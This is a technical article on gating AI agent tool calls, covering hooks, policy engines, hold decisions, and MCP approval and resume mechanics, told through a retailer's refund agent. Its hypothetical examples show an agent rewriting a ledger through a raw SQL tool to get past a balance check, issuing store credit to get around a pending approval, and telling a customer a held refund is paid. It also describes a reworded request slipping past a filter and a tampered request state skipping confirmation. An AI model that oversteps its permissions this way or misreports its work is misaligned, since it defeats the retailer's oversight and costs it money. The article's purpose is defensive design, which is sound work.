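The controls cover different agents and tools. Approvals work even if the tool belongs to an agent that another agent has called. Input guardrails run only for the first agent in a chain, output guardrails only for the agent that writes the final answer, and tool guardrails only on the functions a developer has attached them to. If the retailer's greeting agent hands a customer to the refund agent, an input guardrail on the refund agent doesn't run. OpenAI therefore advises developers to put validation next to the tool that causes the side effect.

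### In the agent's runtime: Azure SRE Agent's hooks

Azure SRE Agent is a Microsoft product that investigates and repairs faults in cloud systems. Microsoft's *Agent Hooks* explains how to run a script or a language model prompt, called a hook, at certain points in the agent's work. A `PreToolUse` hook runs before a tool does. It receives the tool's name and arguments, a flag for operations that write data, and a file containing the conversation. A script can allow the call, deny it or ask the user.

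Microsoft's sample script searches commands for dangerous patterns, including `rm -rf`, which deletes a folder and everything in it. Microsoft warns in the documentation that the script misses `rm -r -f`, which does the same thing, and an equivalent call through another tool.

Someone who uses hooks to enforce a payment limit has more to watch for:

- If a hook crashes, the tool runs, unless the author has changed the hook's failure mode from "allow" to "block". Augment Code's agent also runs the tool if a hook crashes or times out.
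- A `PostToolUse` hook runs after the tool, so it can hide a result but can't prevent the action. Even so, Microsoft's worked example of restarting a PostgreSQL database uses a `PostToolUse` hook as the safeguard against dangerous commands.
- A hook on the main agent doesn't carry over to the agents it starts. A hook for all agents does, but it runs last. If an earlier hook asks the user, the later one never runs, even if it would have denied the call.
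- A hook made from a prompt can't request approval. If its model returns the response that means "ask" in a script, the tool runs and nobody is asked.

In Microsoft's *Tool Access Policies*, a hook that returns "allow" overrides a company-wide rule that denies the tool by name. Only administrators can create hooks, and the system logs each override. A company-wide "ask" rule pauses the agent in Review mode, but in Autonomous mode the system approves the call automatically.

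These defaults make sense for a hook that writes a log, because a logging fault shouldn't stop a repair, but they are wrong for one that checks refunds. A developer can correct most of them but has to know about each one, and the next team to build an agent has to do the same.

*Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (Shlomov, Shoham and colleagues, 2026) describes an approval step in IBM's agent CUGA for agents that write code instead of proposing single tool calls. CUGA scans the finished code for sensitive tools and pauses before running it. In the paper's demonstration, a reworded request gets past a filter on user requests and the agent writes code to delete a database, but the approval step stops the code from running. CUGA's policies also raised task success on two business benchmarks by 15 to 38 percentage points, but those figures measure completed work, not how many harmful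 calls the approval step catches.

*Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) presents a runtime with its own permission checks and states that the runtime doesn't remove the need for secure tools.

### On the model's response

Google's engine checks the model's reply before the agent receives it. *The Workload-Router-Pool Architecture for LLM Inference Optimization* (2026) proposes a simpler check at the same point. A router, which directs requests to different language models, would look up the caller's identity in a table of permitted tools. The paper cites a study of eleven attack scenarios on deployed agents, where every attack that involved unauthorized tool use succeeded because nothing checked the model's choice before the tool ran. That is a good argument for checking tool calls before they run, but a hook or a gateway could also do this.

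A check placed here has access to the conversation, which a judge needs to determine whether the customer requested a refund at all. However, the agent's software can still change the amount after the check, as CASA's designers feared. It can also make calls that no model proposed, such as repeating a refund after a timeout, or use a model that isn't behind the router. If all model traffic depends on the check, an outage may stop the agent from answering even a question about opening hours.

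### Two routes into one ledger

Suppose the refund agent can reach the retailer's ledger through two tools. `issue_refund` goes through the accounting application, which checks the balance. `run_sql` sends any query straight to the database. A developer added `run_sql` so the agent could answer questions about old orders, but the database account the tool uses also has write access.

The agent proposes the $150 refund on O-17, and the application refuses because only $120 is left. The customer insists that the earlier refund never arrived. The agent concludes that the record is wrong and corrects it:

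```sql
UPDATE orders SET refunded = 0 WHERE id = 'O-17';
```

Then it proposes the $150 again. The application calculates that $300 − $0 = $300 is left and pays. It applied its rule correctly both times, but the retailer has now paid back $330 on a $300 order.

| Place of the gate | Refund through `issue_refund` | Update through `run_sql` |
|---|---|---|
| Business application | Checks the balance, but trusts the altered record | Not involved |
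| Shared gateway | Can check the amount, and the balance if it fetches the figure | Receives the query as one string, if the tool uses the gateway at all |
| Agent's runtime | Runs the hook for `issue_refund` | Runs no hook, unless one also covers `run_sql` |
| Model's response | Can compare the refund with the conversation | May detect that nobody authorized a change to the ledger |

A judge that reviews the model's response has a fair chance of stopping the update, unless the customer's story misleads it too. A gateway or hook could search the query for `UPDATE`, but it would also have to cover `INSERT`, `DELETE` and stored procedures, which are programs inside the database that can change the ledger even when the call contains none of these words. A database constraint that prevents refunds from exceeding the price wouldn't help, because a value of zero satisfies it.

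The reliable fix is to give `run_sql` a database account that can read orders but not change them. The database then rejects the update whichever agent or gateway it came through, and nobody has to write a rule that interprets SQL. Microsoft's advice on least privilege follows the same principle that each downstream service should check permissions itself rather than trust an earlier component to have done it. Accountants who occasionally need to correct the ledger by hand can use a separate database account, with a second person's approval.

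### Central rules and rules beside the data

The retailer also has to decide where to write down each rule. One central policy is easier to change, and easier for an auditor to read, than ten sets of application settings. Shlomov and colleagues add that companies with many agents tend to duplicate their rules, and guardrails built separately can give inconsistent results.

Some limits, such as spending budgets per user and for the whole organization, must be enforced centrally because each application can track only its own share of the spending. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) describes a company's gateway for requests to language models from several vendors. The company had evaluated an existing open-source gateway, which handled basic routing but couldn't enforce these budgets.

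Keeping a rule in the system that holds the data makes most sense when the rule uses a lot of data. A three-way match needs the order, the receipt, the invoice and the tolerances for that item and supplier. A gateway that ran the match would need a copy of much of the ERP system's logic, and the copy would be wrong as soon as someone changed a tolerance.

The application's owners also know what its fields mean. Suppose the ERP system compares an order's net total with the approval limits, but the gateway's rule uses the gross total. With 20% tax, the gateway treats a $9,000 order as $10,800. The ERP system sends the order to the project manager and the gateway sends it to the department manager, so both have to approve it.

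Many companies will have rules in both the gateway and the application, and keeping them consistent takes work. When a refund has to pass two limits, the lower one applies. If the gateway's limit rises to $800 while the application's stays at $500, a $600 refund fails at the last step, possibly after the agent has promised the customer the money. If the gateway's limit falls to $300 while the application's stays at $500, the lower limit appears to work until a call bypasses the gateway and the application allows a refund of up to $500.

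*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends checks at every level, from a guard beside the model to a final confirmation by the service. This protects well against a gap in any one check, but wrong refusals add up. If four checks each block 1% of legitimate refunds and their errors are independent, about 3.9% of legitimate refunds are blocked.

*If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* proposes splitting policy into two levels to limit the damage when rules conflict. The data owner writes a policy that sets the most any agent may do, and a separate policy for each agent can narrow that limit but never widen it. For example, if the finance department set a ceiling of $500, the support team could give a new agent a limit of $200 but not $800. If the two teams stop coordinating, the likely result is too many refusals, which customers will complain about.

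Azure SRE Agent's tool policies let local rules widen access. Only a company-wide policy can deny a tool, but any user can add an "allow" rule for a single conversation, and that rule overrides a company-wide requirement to ask for approval. This is convenient for an engineer repairing a server at night. For refunds, it would mean that some calls go through without the manager's approval, and customer complaints wouldn't reveal it.

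SAP lets a company list the changes that restart approval of a purchase order, but custom code can override the list, so an auditor who reads only the settings may be misled. A more dependable method is to run the same past cases through the gateway and a test copy of the application whenever either changes, and to investigate every case where their decisions differ.

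## Choosing between allowing, denying and holding a call

A gate in any position can detect that a $150 refund on O-17 is $30 too high, but the retailer still has to choose what happens next. It could refuse the refund, cut it to $120, or ask a manager whether keeping the customer is worth the extra $30.

### What counts as a hold

A held call changes no record and moves no money while it waits for a person's decision, and its arguments stay as the agent proposed them. The hold ends when the person approves or rejects the call, or when a time limit runs out.

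Several other outcomes also delay a call, change it or bring it to a person's attention:

| Outcome | What happens to the $150 refund | What the payment waits for |
|---|---|---|
| Hold | The call waits unchanged | A manager's decision |
| Denial | The call ends, and the agent may get a reason | A new call that passes |
| Request for missing information | The call waits while software looks up earlier refunds | The figure |
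| Modified call | A refund of $120 runs instead | Nothing |
| Fresh login | The call waits while the account's user proves who they are | A successful login |
| Alert | The $150 goes out and a manager gets a message | Nothing |

A lookup can show that the retailer has already refunded $180, but not whether it should refund another $30. A manager's login doesn't settle that either, because the manager can still refuse the refund.

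These outcomes are easy to confuse because a true-or-false gate returns the same result for several of them. *Not every authorization decision is allow or deny* (Baran, 2026) gives the examples of a large refund that needs a manager's signature and an export of customer records that needs a fresh login. Neither is forbidden, but a true-or-false gate refuses both.

### AARM's five decisions

Errico's AARM specification requires a gate on an agent's actions to support five decisions. ALLOW runs the call, DENY blocks it, and MODIFY runs it with changed arguments. STEP_UP holds the call until a person approves it. DEFER suspends the call when the gate can't choose because its information is insufficient or conflicting.

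The gate starts from the company's written policy and then considers the session so far:

- Some actions are forbidden whatever the context, such as deleting the production database. The decision is DENY.
- Policy may allow an action that doesn't fit what the user asked for. An agent may read customer records and may send email, but if it emails an outsider right after reading the records, the decision is DENY.
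- Policy may deny an action that the user clearly requested, such as deleting their own test data. The decision is ALLOW or STEP_UP, depending on how confident the gate is.
- If the evidence doesn't settle the matter, the decision is DEFER.

AARM requires DEFER in three situations: a rule needs a fact that the session doesn't yet contain, two rules of equal priority conflict, or a confidence score falls below the company's threshold. When a deferred call's time runs out, the gate denies it by default and must never allow it. Later calls that depend on its result wait too, while unrelated calls should go ahead. If too many calls are waiting in one session, the gate denies any further ones.

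Vanta, a compliance software company, donated the specification to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, in April 2026 (Errico, 2026, *Vanta donates AARM to the Cloud Security Alliance*). Few platforms conform to it so far. In August, Airia (2026), a vendor whose gateway conforms, put the number at fewer than ten.

### Where the five decisions overlap

DEFER and STEP_UP are the hardest to distinguish. AARM allows either software or a person to resolve a deferred call, and a deferred call that waits for a person is effectively a hold. Low confidence can also lead to either outcome. If policy denies an action by default, the user seems to have asked for it, and the gate's confidence is low, one part of the specification calls for human confirmation and another for DEFER. Cloud Security Alliance's *Operationalizing the Agentic Control Plane* (2026) lists an approval service and a deferral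 service as separate components, so someone has to decide which one receives the call.

A workable test for holding a call is whether software could resolve the open question without a person. If the gate lacks the refunded total for O-17, it should fetch the figure rather than waste a manager's time. Only a manager can decide whether to make an exception, so the gate should hold a call that needs one.

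The name STEP_UP can also be confusing, because in identity systems "stepping up" usually means logging in more securely. Ping Identity's *Hardening PingAM authorization* (2026) uses the term for a higher authentication level. If a team connected AARM's STEP_UP to a login prompt, the refund agent's account would have to authenticate again, but no manager would see the refund.

MODIFY can be harmless, as when it removes the spaces from an account number, or it can amount to a partial refusal, as when it cuts a $150 payment to $120. The agent may already have promised the customer $150. Denying the call and telling the agent that $120 is left usually leads to the same payment, but it lets the agent first ask whether the customer would prefer an exchange. For amounts and recipients, denial with a reason is usually better.

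### Gates that only allow or deny

Like Google's policy engine, Amazon's AgentCore Policy can allow or deny a call but can't hold it. AWS added a good deal to AgentCore during 2026, but not the ability to hold a call. IT-Online's *Check Point announces integration with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (December 2026) reports that customers can now feed another company's security checks into AgentCore's rules, but the result is still allow or deny. The same month, AWS previewed Greenlight, a service that helps companies draft rules and check them for conflicts. Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (2026) says it blocks calls that violate the rules and mentions no way to hold one.

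AgentCore's temporal policies, which read a record of the session, come closest. AWS shows a rule that permits an action only after an approval and lets each approval count once. Adapted to refunds, it would be:

```
permit (
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"RefundTarget___issue_refund",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"<gateway-arn>"
) when temporal {
  !AgentCore::Action::"RefundTarget___issue_refund"::response{ eventResource: resource }
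  since within 1h
  AgentCore::Action::"RefundTarget___approve_refund"::response{ eventResource: resource }
};
```

The rule permits a refund if an `approve_refund` call succeeded within the past hour and no refund has gone through since. The retailer already has a rule permitting refunds up to $500, so this one allows larger refunds that meet these conditions.

The rule works only if the retailer controls who can call `approve_refund`. In AWS's example, the "approval" is a balance lookup, which the agent can do itself. The retailer would need to reserve the approval tool for managers' accounts, and the manager's call would have to carry the agent's session identifier, because the record covers only one session. The gate also denies the $600 refund instead of holding it, so the agent has to propose it again after the manager has approved.

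The retailer needs another component to make a call wait. AWS advises customers to connect high-risk tools to Step Functions, its workflow service, and to send approval requests through its messaging services. Classmethod's *I tried out the Human in the Loop handler for Strands Agents* demonstrates another option, a handler for an agent-building kit that pauses the agent before a tool call and asks a person whether to proceed. A pause inside the agent's own software protects the retailer only while that software works properly, so the gate should still deny any large refund that arrives without an approval.

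Baran, whose company Cerbos sells a policy engine, defends limiting the engine's decisions to allow or deny because this keeps the log unambiguous. The engine also doesn't have to store pending requests, approver lists and reminder schedules, which companies already keep in their ticketing systems. It can attach a note to a denial saying that a manager's approval would change the decision. This division of labour is sound, but it depends on another program reading the note. Otherwise, the customer is simply refused, even though the retailer didn't intend the refusal to be final.

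### When several rules match

Suppose the retailer allows refunds up to $500, holds any refund to a customer who has already had three this month, and denies refunds to bank accounts linked to fraud. A $200 refund to one of those accounts, for a customer who has had four refunds this month, matches all three rules.

The usual solution is to rank the decisions by strictness and apply the strictest:

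allow < hold < deny

If no rule matches, the gate denies the call. If several match, deny takes precedence over hold, and hold over allow. An allow rule means that its author has no objection, a hold rule requires approval before the call runs, and a deny rule forbids the call, so when all three match, denying the call is the only outcome that breaks none of them.

Deny should outrank hold, and hold should outrank allow. If hold outranked deny, as it can with Azure SRE Agent's hooks, a manager in a hurry could release money to an account on the fraud list. If allow outranked hold, the rule allowing refunds up to $500 would let them through even when frequent refunds should trigger a hold.

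With the strictest-wins ranking, the order of the rules in the file doesn't matter. Once one rule has allowed a call, any further rule can only make the outcome stricter, so the fraud team can add a rule without reading everyone else's. The gate should check the deny rules before it contacts anyone, or managers will review refunds that a deny rule would block anyway.

Most access-control products also put denial first. Ping Identity says that in its access manager, a denial takes precedence by default, and every policy that applies has to allow the request. But companies can often choose another method. Axiomatics' *Combining algorithms* lists nine, including one where a permit takes precedence and one that uses the first applicable rule. With the latter, moving a line in the file can turn a hold into an allow.

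AARM gives each rule a priority number instead. In Errico's samples, the rule against deleting a database has priority 1,000, and one that blocks outside email after the agent has read personal data has priority 100. Priority numbers make it easy to add exceptions, such as skipping the hold on refunds for a recalled product. But an allow rule with priority 200 would also override another team's deny rule with priority 100. And when an allow rule and a deny rule have the same priority, AARM defers the call, while Cedar would deny it. It seems safer to write the exception into the hold rule ("unless the product is on the recall list") and keep the strict ranking.

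Two hold rules can also match at once. When several approval rules cover a tool, TrueFoundry, another gateway vendor, applies the most specific one. That works if the only question is which manager to ask. If the finance department requires one approval and the fraud team another, the retailer needs both. All the rules need to run again on a modified call, because the new arguments may match different ones.

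### When a hold is worth its cost

A hold takes up a manager's time and makes the customer wait. Whether that is worthwhile depends on seven quantities:

- *p*, the chance that the call is bad
- *L*, the loss if a bad call runs
- *d*, the share of bad calls that reviewers catch
- *c*, the cost of a review
- *w*, the cost of the delay
- *f*, the share of good calls that reviewers wrongly refuse
- *B*, the benefit lost when they refuse a good call

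If the retailer allows every call of a certain kind, the average result per call is

(1 − *p*) × *B* − *p* × *L*

If it holds them all, it keeps most of the benefit, suffers only the losses that reviewers miss, and pays for the reviews and the delay:

(1 − *p*) × (1 − *f*) × *B* − *p* × (1 − *d*) × *L* − *c* − *w*

Subtracting the first from the second shows that a hold is better than allowing the call when

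*p* × *L* × *d* > *c* + *w* + (1 − *p*) × *f* × *B*

The left side is the expected loss that reviewers prevent, and the right side is the expected cost of holding the call. Suppose that 1% of calls are bad and reviewers catch 60% of them. A review costs $5 and the delay costs $2. Reviewers also wrongly refuse 2% of good calls, at $20 each, so the right side is 5 + 2 + 0.99 × 0.02 × 20, or about $7.40. If a bad call would lose $2,000, the left side is $12 and the retailer should hold the call. If it would lose $500, the left side is $3 and the retailer should let the call run. The two sides are equal at a loss of about $1,230.

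The inequality leaves out denial. A denied call brings no benefit and causes no loss, so its average result is zero, or somewhat worse if the customer then phones the support desk. With the same numbers, the three choices compare like this:

| Possible loss | Allow | Hold | Deny |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | **+$14.80** | +$10.40 | $0 |
| $2,000 | −$0.20 | **+$4.40** | $0 |
| $5,000 | −$30.20 | −$7.60 | **$0** |

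Holding is best only for losses between about $1,230 and $3,100. Above $3,100, the bad calls that reviewers miss, together with the $7 for review and delay, cost more than the good calls bring in. This upper limit depends heavily on *B*. If refusing a proper refund cost the retailer $200 in complaints and lost business, holds would be best from about $1,830 to $46,800.

The gate's check has already established that the $150 refund on O-17 is $30 too high, so the only reason to involve a manager is goodwill. Suppose that when the manager agrees, giving up the $30 keeps a customer worth $50, a gain of $20. The review and the delay cost $7, so holding the call is worthwhile only if the manager would agree more than 35% of the time. Otherwise the gate should deny the call and return a message to the agent that $120 is left.

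### When nobody knows how often calls are bad

Of the seven quantities, *p* is the hardest to measure, and a small error in it can change the decision. For a possible loss of $2,000, the best choice under the formulas is to allow the call if *p* is 0.5%, hold it if *p* is 1% and deny it if *p* is 2%. A retailer that audits 300 past refunds and finds no bad ones can only conclude, with 95% confidence, that *p* is below about 1%. It would need to audit roughly 490 refunds and find no bad ones to rule out the values of *p* at which holding is the best choice.

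An agent's record can help with the estimate. AWS describes a filter that compares each tool call with the agent's usual pattern, and the agent's stated confidence with its past accuracy. Overconfident failures count double. But a good record is weak evidence about a call the agent proposes just after reading a malicious message, and a new model version may behave differently from the old one. AWS treats the filter as a fast first check and relies on strict rules after it.

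The retailer can also raise *p* by choosing more carefully which calls to hold. Suppose 10 of 1,000 refunds are bad, and a rule about frequent refunds selects 50 calls that include 6 of the bad ones. Among those 50, *p* is 12%, and holding a call is better than allowing it once the possible loss exceeds about $100. AWS similarly advises using software to filter out clear violations so that people see only the ambiguous cases.

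Holding every step of a long task rarely makes sense. According to ITWeb's *AWS creates gateway to ‘trust’ AI agents*, AWS chief executive Matt Garman said that an agent with a 0.1% error rate gets through 1,000 steps without a mistake only about 35% of the time. But holding all 1,000 steps at $7.40 each would cost $7,400. At that error rate, a hold pays only on steps where a mistake could cost more than about $12,300, and most steps in such a task only read data.

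### Harm that nobody can undo

Errico distinguishes effects that a company can reverse, such as a deletion with a recovery option, from those it can't, such as a sent email. Some effects also trigger others in connected systems. If staff can reverse most mistakes, an alert may be better than a hold. In the $2,000 example, a hold prevents an average loss of $12 per call and costs $2 in delay. An alert avoids the delay but saves only the money that staff can recover. If reviewers are equally accurate either way, the alert is better once staff can recover more than five-sixths of the money. They could recover that much from unspent store credit, but probably not from a bank transfer to a fraudster.

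At the other extreme, a call can have a positive average gain and still carry an unacceptable risk of ruin. Suppose the agent uses a database tool 10,000 times a year, with a benefit of $200 each time, but one call in 100,000 would destroy records worth $10 million, enough to close the business. With the other numbers unchanged, holding these calls gives an average gain of about $150 per call, so under the formula, the retailer should hold them. But reviewers miss 40% of the bad calls, which leaves about a 4% chance each year of losing the company. Most owners would not accept that risk. For harm on this scale, the retailer should set a limit on the probability itself. If a hold can't meet that limit, the retailer should deny the call or replace the tool with one that can't destroy the records.

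One tool or workflow may need different decisions for different actions. *The Security Autonomy Matrix*, a guide for security teams, uses the example of an agent that removes phishing emails. The agent can safely read every mailbox, but a wrong deletion can permanently destroy a legitimate message. The guide therefore sets the agent's independence separately for each kind of action.

### When customers learn the threshold

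The formula treats *p* as fixed, but fraudsters adapt to the rule. If the retailer holds refunds above $1,230, they will ask for $1,200. Suppose 5% of refunds just below the threshold are bad as a result. Allowing one of these refunds then loses about $41 on average, and holding it loses about $12. The formulas therefore favour denying refunds that the retailer's rule allows unchecked. Lowering the threshold mostly shifts the fraud to smaller refunds, and the retailer still needs to total each customer's refunds to catch claims split into smaller ones.

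Holding some smaller refunds at random makes knowing the threshold less useful to someone making false claims. If the retailer also holds a random 5% of smaller refunds, the average cost is about 37 cents per refund. Each bad smaller refund then has a 3% chance of being caught (5% × 60%), and someone who makes 20 such claims has about a 46% chance that a reviewer catches at least one. The drawback is that two identical refunds can get different treatment, so the log has to record that the choice was random.

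Thresholds also leak through error messages. In Baran's sample, the note attached to a denied refund contains the limit, 500. Software needs that figure to route the request, but if the agent repeats it, the customer learns how much to ask for next time. Baran suggests a fixed code for the software and separate wording for the person.

A persistent customer may get a bad refund approved without knowing the threshold. In TrueFoundry's gateway, an approver's refusal applies to one request, and the next call to the tool creates a new request. Repeated attempts therefore improve the customer's chances, as they do with a model judge. If reviewers miss 40% of bad refunds and judge each request independently, at least one of three attempts succeeds 78% of the time. The retailer can prevent this by storing each refusal with the order and having the gate deny the same refund when the agent proposes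 it again.

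## Suspending a held call and resuming it

The retailer needs a record of the held call before it can store the manager's answer with the order. Suppose the gate holds the $150 refund on O-17 because the extra $30 might keep the customer, and the manager is in meetings for the next three hours. By the time the manager answers, the customer has probably closed the chat, and the program that ran the agent may have stopped.

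### What the record contains

The gate should write down everything that another program would need to finish the refund or drop it:

```json
{
  "hold_id": "H-88",
  "status": "pending",
  "tool": "issue_refund",
  "arguments": { "order_id": "O-17", "amount": 150, "currency": "USD" },
  "requester": { "agent": "refund-agent",
                 "account": "support@retailer.example",
                 "conversation": "C-5521" },
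  "rule": "refund-above-balance, version 12",
  "figures": { "paid": 300, "refunded": 180 },
  "expires": "2026-12-05T17:00:00Z",
  "idempotency_key": "refund-H-88"
}
```

The arguments must be exactly the ones the agent proposed. It is safer to run the stored call after approval than to have the model propose the refund again, because the model might write a different amount. The requester field shows whose authority the call used and which conversation should get the outcome. The manager can see why the call stopped from the rule's name and version, which an auditor can still understand after someone has rewritten the rule. The two figures are the ones the gate read, and a later check can compare them with the current ones to decide whether the approval still applies.

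Without an expiry time, a manager clearing an old queue in March could approve a refund that the customer stopped wanting in December.

### Why an open connection can't wait for a manager

The simplest way to hold a call is not to answer it until somebody decides. Permit's MCP gateway does this, according to *Require human approval for agent tool calls*. The agent's software needs no changes, because a call waiting for approval looks like a call to a slow tool. The gateway rejects the call if nobody decides within five minutes, though an approver can extend this to an hour. It cancels the request if the agent's connection drops, and by default it keeps at most 50 requests waiting. This suits a team that watches its queue, but the retailer's refund would time out while the manager was in meetings.

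Allowing more time doesn't fix the design. Roth and McCaffrey (2026) explain why in *SEP-2322*, the proposal that changed how MCP handles such pauses. A large service runs many copies of its server, and a load balancer sends each request to whichever copy is free. If copy A keeps the refund in memory while it waits, the answer may arrive at copy B, which has no record of the refund. The company can give all the copies a shared database or make the load balancer send related requests to the same copy, but with the second option a crash of copy A loses the refund. With either option, copy A has to stay in memory for as long as the person takes to answer, which Roth and McCaffrey point out could be days, months or forever.

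In *Non-blocking human-in-the-loop agents*, Caldeira (2026) adds two everyday causes of failure. Network equipment closes connections left idle too long, and a routine software update shuts down the copy of the program that was waiting.

### A hold through multi round-trip requests

Since July 2026, an MCP server that needs an answer in the middle of a call has had to end the call and ask the client to come back. Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* sets out the exchange. The client sends the refund as request 41, and the server replies:

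```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 41,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "input_required",
    "inputRequests": {
      "confirm": {
        "method": "elicitation/create",
        "params": {
          "mode": "form",
          "message": "Refund $150 on O-17, $30 above the balance?",
          "requestedSchema": {
            "type": "object",
            "properties": { "confirmed": { "type": "boolean" } },
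            "required": ["confirmed"]
          }
        }
      }
    },
    "requestState": "v1.8fK2c..."
  }
}
```

Request 41 is now over, and no connection stays open. `inputRequests` contains the question, which MCP calls an elicitation. `requestState` is a string that only the server understands, in which it packs whatever it needs to continue. The client shows the question to its user and then sends the original call again under a new number, with the answer and the unchanged string (metadata left out here):

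```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 42,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "issue_refund",
    "arguments": { "order_id": "O-17", "amount": 150, "currency": "USD" },
    "inputResponses": {
      "confirm": { "action": "accept", "content": { "confirmed": true } }
    },
    "requestState": "v1.8fK2c..."
  }
}
```

Any copy of the server can process request 42, because the request contains everything needed. The user can also decline, or cancel by closing the window. The server should check both fields of the answer, because if the user submits the form with the box unticked, the answer is "accept" with `confirmed` set to false.

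### Why the server can't trust the state it gets back

The client keeps `requestState` between the two requests, so a malicious or compromised client can change it. *Designing requestState for Multi Round-Trip Requests* (Körbächer, 2026) gives the example of a tool that deletes files. The server's state records step 1, waiting for confirmation to delete files a, b and c. The client changes the step to 2 and the target to a system password file, then sends the state back. A server that accepts this state skips the confirmation and deletes the password file. Encoding the state in base64 doesn't prevent this, because anyone can decode it, edit it and encode it again.

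The specification therefore requires servers to treat the state as if an attacker had written it. If the state affects authorization or business logic, the server must protect its integrity, for example with an HMAC, a short code computed from the state and a secret key. A client without the key can't compute the right code for an altered state. The server should also include the user's identity, a short expiry time and a digest of the original call in the protected state. It can then reject the state if another user submits it or if someone attaches it to a different call, such as a $400 refund.

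These checks don't make the state single-use. If the client sends request 42 twice before the state expires, both copies have a valid code, the right user and the right arguments, so both pass and the retailer pays $150 twice. Caldeira's demonstration, in which an agent asks for confirmation before it deletes database tables, has the same limitation. It signs the database's name, the script's name and the time, and accepts the state for five minutes, but the signed state doesn't show whether it has already been used. Reuse matters less there than with a refund, because deleting the same table twice does little extra harm.

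Only a record on the server can show that a state has been used. For the refund, that means marking H-88 as used in a database that all the copies share. Körbächer accepts this overhead but limits it to operations that must not run twice.

According to Model Context Protocol's *Multi-round-trip requests*, the standard server in MCP's Python software kit automatically encrypts the state and ties it to the tool, the arguments and, where the kit has checked an access token, the user. By default, the state expires after 600 seconds. The default key exists only in the running program's memory, so after a restart the server rejects every state it issued before. According to the documentation, this is the most common reason for a rejection, ahead of attacks, and giving every copy of the server the same stored key prevents it.

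### The question goes to whoever is at the client

An elicitation goes to the client's own user. Cloudflare's *The next generation of MCP* mentions a billing tool that requests confirmation before it issues a refund. That works when the user is an employee who is allowed to approve the refund, but not in the retailer's chat, where the user is the customer.

The server can also send a link to a web page instead of a form. Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026) requires the server to check who opens the link, and the person who completes an authorization must be the one who started the request. Otherwise Alice could send her link to Bob, and Bob would connect his own account to her session without realising it. The same rule stops a support clerk from forwarding the link to a manager for a decision. Unlike with a form, an "accept" shows only that the user agreed to open the page, not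 that they finished what was on it.

Even with a form, an "accept" is only a message from the client's software, so the server can't verify that a person made the decision. The sample client in the Python documentation, for example, answers every elicitation with "accept" without showing it to anyone. The retailer should therefore take the manager's decision through its own approval system, where the manager signs in, and use MCP only to tell the agent what is happening.

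### Three ways to wait for someone else

MCP's Tasks extension is designed for long waits, including human approvals. Instead of a result, the server returns a task identifier and a status. The client checks the status at intervals and can use the same identifier after a restart. Model Context Protocol's *Tasks* requires the server to store the task before returning the identifier. For O-17, the server could leave the task marked "working" while its approval system contacts the manager. If it used the status "input_required" instead, the question would again go to the customer. The client must support the extension, and not all clients do.

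TrueFoundry's gateway uses its own convention for held calls. According to TrueFoundry's *MCP Tool Approvals*, the agent gets an ordinary successful result with a message that approval is pending and metadata that includes `approval_status: "pending"` and a request number. After the approval, the agent has to make the call again for it to run. In *The Human Gate*, written for TrueFoundry, Wang (2026) stresses that "pending" is not an MCP state, so a client that follows the protocol perfectly may still not recognize that it should wait.

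Under TrueFoundry's convention, the refund goes through only if the chat program repeats the call after the manager approves. If the program shuts down for good before doing so, the customer gets no money. Under the Tasks extension, the server can pay the refund itself after the approval, and the chat program checks back only to learn the result.

A durable workflow doesn't need a second call either, because the program that waits also makes the payment. The workflow saves its progress, stops using a processor, and continues when an event arrives. Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns* describes one whose `waitForApproval()` function can wait for months or longer without keeping an agent running. Its sample workflow for employee expenses checks the amount, reports that it is waiting, waits up to seven days for approval, and then processes the expense. For O-17, the agent would start a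 similar workflow and tell the customer that a manager will decide. The agent could then close the conversation, and the workflow would pay the refund after approval.

A developer who copies that sample should add a check for an expired wait. In another sample on the same page, an expired wait returns no approval, and the program raises an error. The main sample has no such check, so if an expired wait does return an empty value, the workflow would go on to process an expense that nobody had approved.

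### When the agent misunderstands the hold

A model can mistake a pending result for success. TrueFoundry's pending result sets `isError` to false, which is accurate because nothing has failed. But a model that calls `issue_refund` and gets this result may tell the customer that the money is on its way. The customer then has a written promise, so the manager's later decision has little effect.

A clear message helps, such as "No money has been paid. A manager will decide by 5 p.m. Do not tell the customer that the refund is approved." But the retailer shouldn't rely on the model to obey it. The agent's software can check the status itself, send the customer a fixed message, and withhold the "refund completed" template until the payment records contain a refund. MCP's own mechanisms are less ambiguous, because the result type is `input_required` or `task`. Roth and McCaffrey also propose that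 clients treat any result type they don't recognize as an invalid response, so an older client should report a problem instead of a refund.

Reporting the hold as an error causes a different problem, because agents retry after errors. The agent might propose the refund five times in ten minutes and put five requests in the manager's queue. If the manager approves all five and no other check stops the duplicates, the customer gets $750. AgentValet's *How pending approvals work for agents* warns that repeating an action queues another approval. AgentValet also provides a separate tool that lists the agent's pending actions. TrueFoundry instead reuses the pending request when the same requester calls the same tool again.

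Each system needs a rule for which calls count as the same. TrueFoundry's test, as documented, doesn't compare the arguments. If the refund agent makes every call under one account, a $400 refund on O-22 would be treated as part of the pending request for O-17. Comparing all the arguments exactly is too strict because models rephrase arguments when they retry, as Munjal observed at an MCP developer conference. If the refund tool had a "reason" field, "parcel lost" might become "parcel never arrived", and the gate would treat the retry as new. A better test for refunds compares the order, item and currency and ignores free text. Including the item keeps the refunds separate when a customer returns two lamps from one order. If a retry has a new amount, the gate should return a message that a refund for this item is already pending.

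An agent may also look for another way to satisfy the customer. With the refund on hold, it calls `issue_store_credit` for $150, which needs no approval. Three hours later the manager approves the refund, and the customer has received $300 for a $150 claim. The hold therefore has to apply to the order as well as the call. While H-88 is pending, the gate can refuse every other tool that gives the customer value on O-17. The retailer can also reserve the $120 balance, as it would for a refund in progress, if store credit draws on the same balance.

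### Restarts and repeated approvals

If the gate keeps its holds only in memory, a restart erases them, and the manager's approval refers to a request that no longer exists. The gate can apply the rule for MCP tasks to any hold, storing the record before it tells the agent that the call is pending. If the program crashes between these two steps, the agent gets no answer and tries again, and the gate finds the existing record.

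The agent also has state to save, such as the conversation and its place in the plan. Caldeira's demonstration pauses the agent with LangGraph, an agent framework that can restore its position later. He warns that this is a convenience for the user and doesn't replace the server's check. A restored agent may act as if a call was approved when it wasn't.

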